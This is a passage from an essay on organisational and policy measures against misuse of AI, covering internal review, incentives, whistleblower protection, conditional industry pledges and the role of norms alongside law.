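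Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI were more likely to take each of eight precautions. The association was strongest for adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, which is also the precaution most closely related to misuse. The odds ratio for such testing was 14, which Smith and colleagues describe as 14 times more likely under a policy, but that wording overstates the difference in probability. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, the same odds ratio would imply about 43 per cent of those with one, less than nine times the share.

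Even that may overstate the effect of a policy. Respondents reported both their employer's policies and their own conduct, and someone who does adversarial testing is more likely to know that a policy exists. The survey also included anyone in the field who used generative AI at work, so most respondents weren't building advanced models.

A misuse reviewer needs some power as well as a title. Engineers often think product managers decide ethical questions, but the managers in this study thought their own superiors did. A reviewer without power could easily end up depending on busy managers to make time for her. A company would do better to appoint someone who can delay a release, and to require engineers to tell her about any potential misuse they notice.

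### Reviewing at the design stage

Early review catches problems while changes are still easy to make. The life scientists in Greene and colleagues' study expected the release of dangerous information to be easiest to address while designing research, and more than half of the researchers in Stanford's review reported that the review had influenced their designs. Moonshot's cuts to its training data are an example from AI, because a company has to decide on such cuts before it trains the model.

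But AI developers often don't know at the design stage what a model will be able to do, whereas a biologist who plans to make a virus more transmissible has chosen that goal. Anthropic and OpenAI learned what their models could do to cryptography only by testing them. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking than its predecessor despite the cuts, perhaps because Moonshot kept its general coding skills. An AI company therefore needs a second review after training, when it has already spent the money and most wants to release the model. The design-stage approval could do harm at that point if managers treat it as proof that somebody has already dealt with misuse.

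### Discussing misuse in team meetings

Regular discussion could remind people about misuse and let worried employees see that others share their concerns. In Plemmons and colleagues' trials, laboratory discussions improved attitudes towards talking about ethics, but the trials didn't show that anyone did better research.

Surgeons have tested something similar on a larger scale. Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the team pauses before an operation to introduce themselves and mention any concerns. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals worldwide, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals adopted the checklist. In a 2014 study of hospitals in Ontario, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Neither study was randomised, and the Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent. But some teams there may also have ticked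 the boxes without really talking. A misuse discussion is most likely to fail in the same way. A team leader could make this less likely by asking the most junior people to speak first.

Outsiders might also raise questions that engineers don't. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed more than 100,000 AI papers. In papers by teams that included a social scientist or humanities scholar, about 21 per cent of the sentences examined dealt with ethics or society, compared with 8 per cent for teams of only computer scientists. However, the subject may have determined the team, since a computer scientist who wants to study hate speech has a reason to recruit a social scientist. Sentences on topics such as health care also counted, so a paper could score highly without mentioning misuse.

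### Telling staff what their colleagues believe

If employees privately care about misuse but think their colleagues don't, correcting that mistake may be enough to change what they do. The best evidence comes from a very different setting, Riyadh, where Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, about 32 per cent of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

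In July 2026, 1,171 AI company staff signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge here means that each signatory now knows what the others think and knows that the others know this too.

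A petition can't show what most employees think, because it lists only those who agree and are willing to have their employer know it. An anonymous poll would be better, if the company publishes the result whatever it is. But a poll will change little if people already judge their colleagues' views correctly, as language-technology researchers did on average in 2022. If most employees turn out not to care, the result could even discourage those who do.

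### Rewarding caution in promotion

A product manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In their survey, 37 per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly. Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight precautions, including audits and tests for bias. The other two were protecting private data and documenting how a system works, which one person can often do without much help. This fits the idea that people will take easy precautions anyway but need a reward for harder ones. The same pattern would also appear if the companies that offer incentives have more money for audits.

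Rewarding engineers for caution is difficult because nobody can count the crimes they prevented. A company would have to reward something it can see, and employees would adapt to that. Employers who pay bonuses for injury-free months face a similar problem, because workers can earn the bonus by not reporting injuries. If an AI company rewarded people for blocking releases, they would probably block many, some of them needlessly. The company could instead assess how well someone investigated a risk, whether or not she approved the release.

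### Protecting people who object

Protecting people who speak up reduces their risk, which matters most to those with visas to renew or shares they would lose by leaving. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Fraud may be easier for employees to spot there, and a reward offers more than protection alone, but the difference is large.

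Most whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal, and releasing a model that criminals might misuse is usually legal. A 2025 California law goes further by protecting some employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger. But it mainly covers people whose job is to manage serious safety risks, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who worried that a voice-cloning model would help gangs defraud pensioners.

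Even with complete legal protection, someone who objects depends on her colleagues' goodwill and on future employers. Such protection also doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a danger.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

A company that holds back on its own may lose business without preventing any misuse, just as a laboratory can be beaten to publication if it is the only one reviewing its work for possible misuse. A *conditional pledge* removes that risk because it takes effect only once enough rivals have signed. Each company can honestly say it would accept a delay if the others did.

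The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only after 65 countries had ratified it, which happened in 1996. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests set a much harder condition, requiring all 44 countries on a list to ratify it. Several still haven't, so it has never taken effect.

The number of companies that must sign a pledge before it takes effect matters a good deal. If each of six AI companies independently has a 70 per cent chance of signing, a pledge that needs all six has a 12 per cent chance of taking effect. A pledge that needs any four has a 74 per cent chance, but one or two rivals may then remain free to race ahead. Companies that sign might still cheat unless somebody can check what they are training. An agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break competition law.

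AI companies seem to find it easier to move together. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Each may have been more willing to speak once another had, though they may have arranged it beforehand. An endorsement is also much weaker than a pledge with a threshold and inspections. *Pacing the Frontier* isn't such a pledge either, since it asks the government for tools and doesn't commit any of its signatories to slowing down.

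That same month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". This is a reasonable objection to slowing down alone, but a conditional pledge could require Chinese companies to sign before it bound anyone. It is harder to know whether either side would trust the other to keep the pledge.

Suppose that 300 engineers at an AI company would refuse to work on a dangerous release, but only if at least 200 others refused too. They could each register this with a trusted outsider, who would reveal the names only if enough people signed up, so nobody would have to object alone. But signing requires no further action until the threshold is reached, so some people might sign and then back out when they had to keep their promise.

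### Norms and the law

Critics object that relying on norms tends to put the blame on engineers for their employers' decisions, and that voluntary promises give politicians a reason to put off legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States kept to self-regulation when six companies signed the September accord. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

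It is hard to know whether the accord delayed any law, because the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules anyway. Recombinant DNA is a clearer precedent. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, American scientists worked under federal guidelines tied to research funding, and several bills to regulate the research failed in Congress. The lack of a law probably did little harm, since the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared.

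After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let firms benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Companies could abuse the AI accord in the same way, at least until the auditors can publish their findings or somebody can punish a company for ignoring them.

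A common argument is that rules depend on the people who apply them. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was mainly after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Similarly, an auditor at an AI company will struggle to find out which tests the company skipped unless an engineer is willing to tell them.

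This reply justifies having norms in addition to laws, but not in place of them. Smith and colleagues think regulation may be necessary to make companies reward responsible conduct, and they warn against asking individuals to bear the ethical risk for a whole organisation. A fair division of responsibility would match each party's duty to its power. An engineer can report what she has noticed, but only her employer can postpone the release, and only a government can make the employer's competitors wait too.
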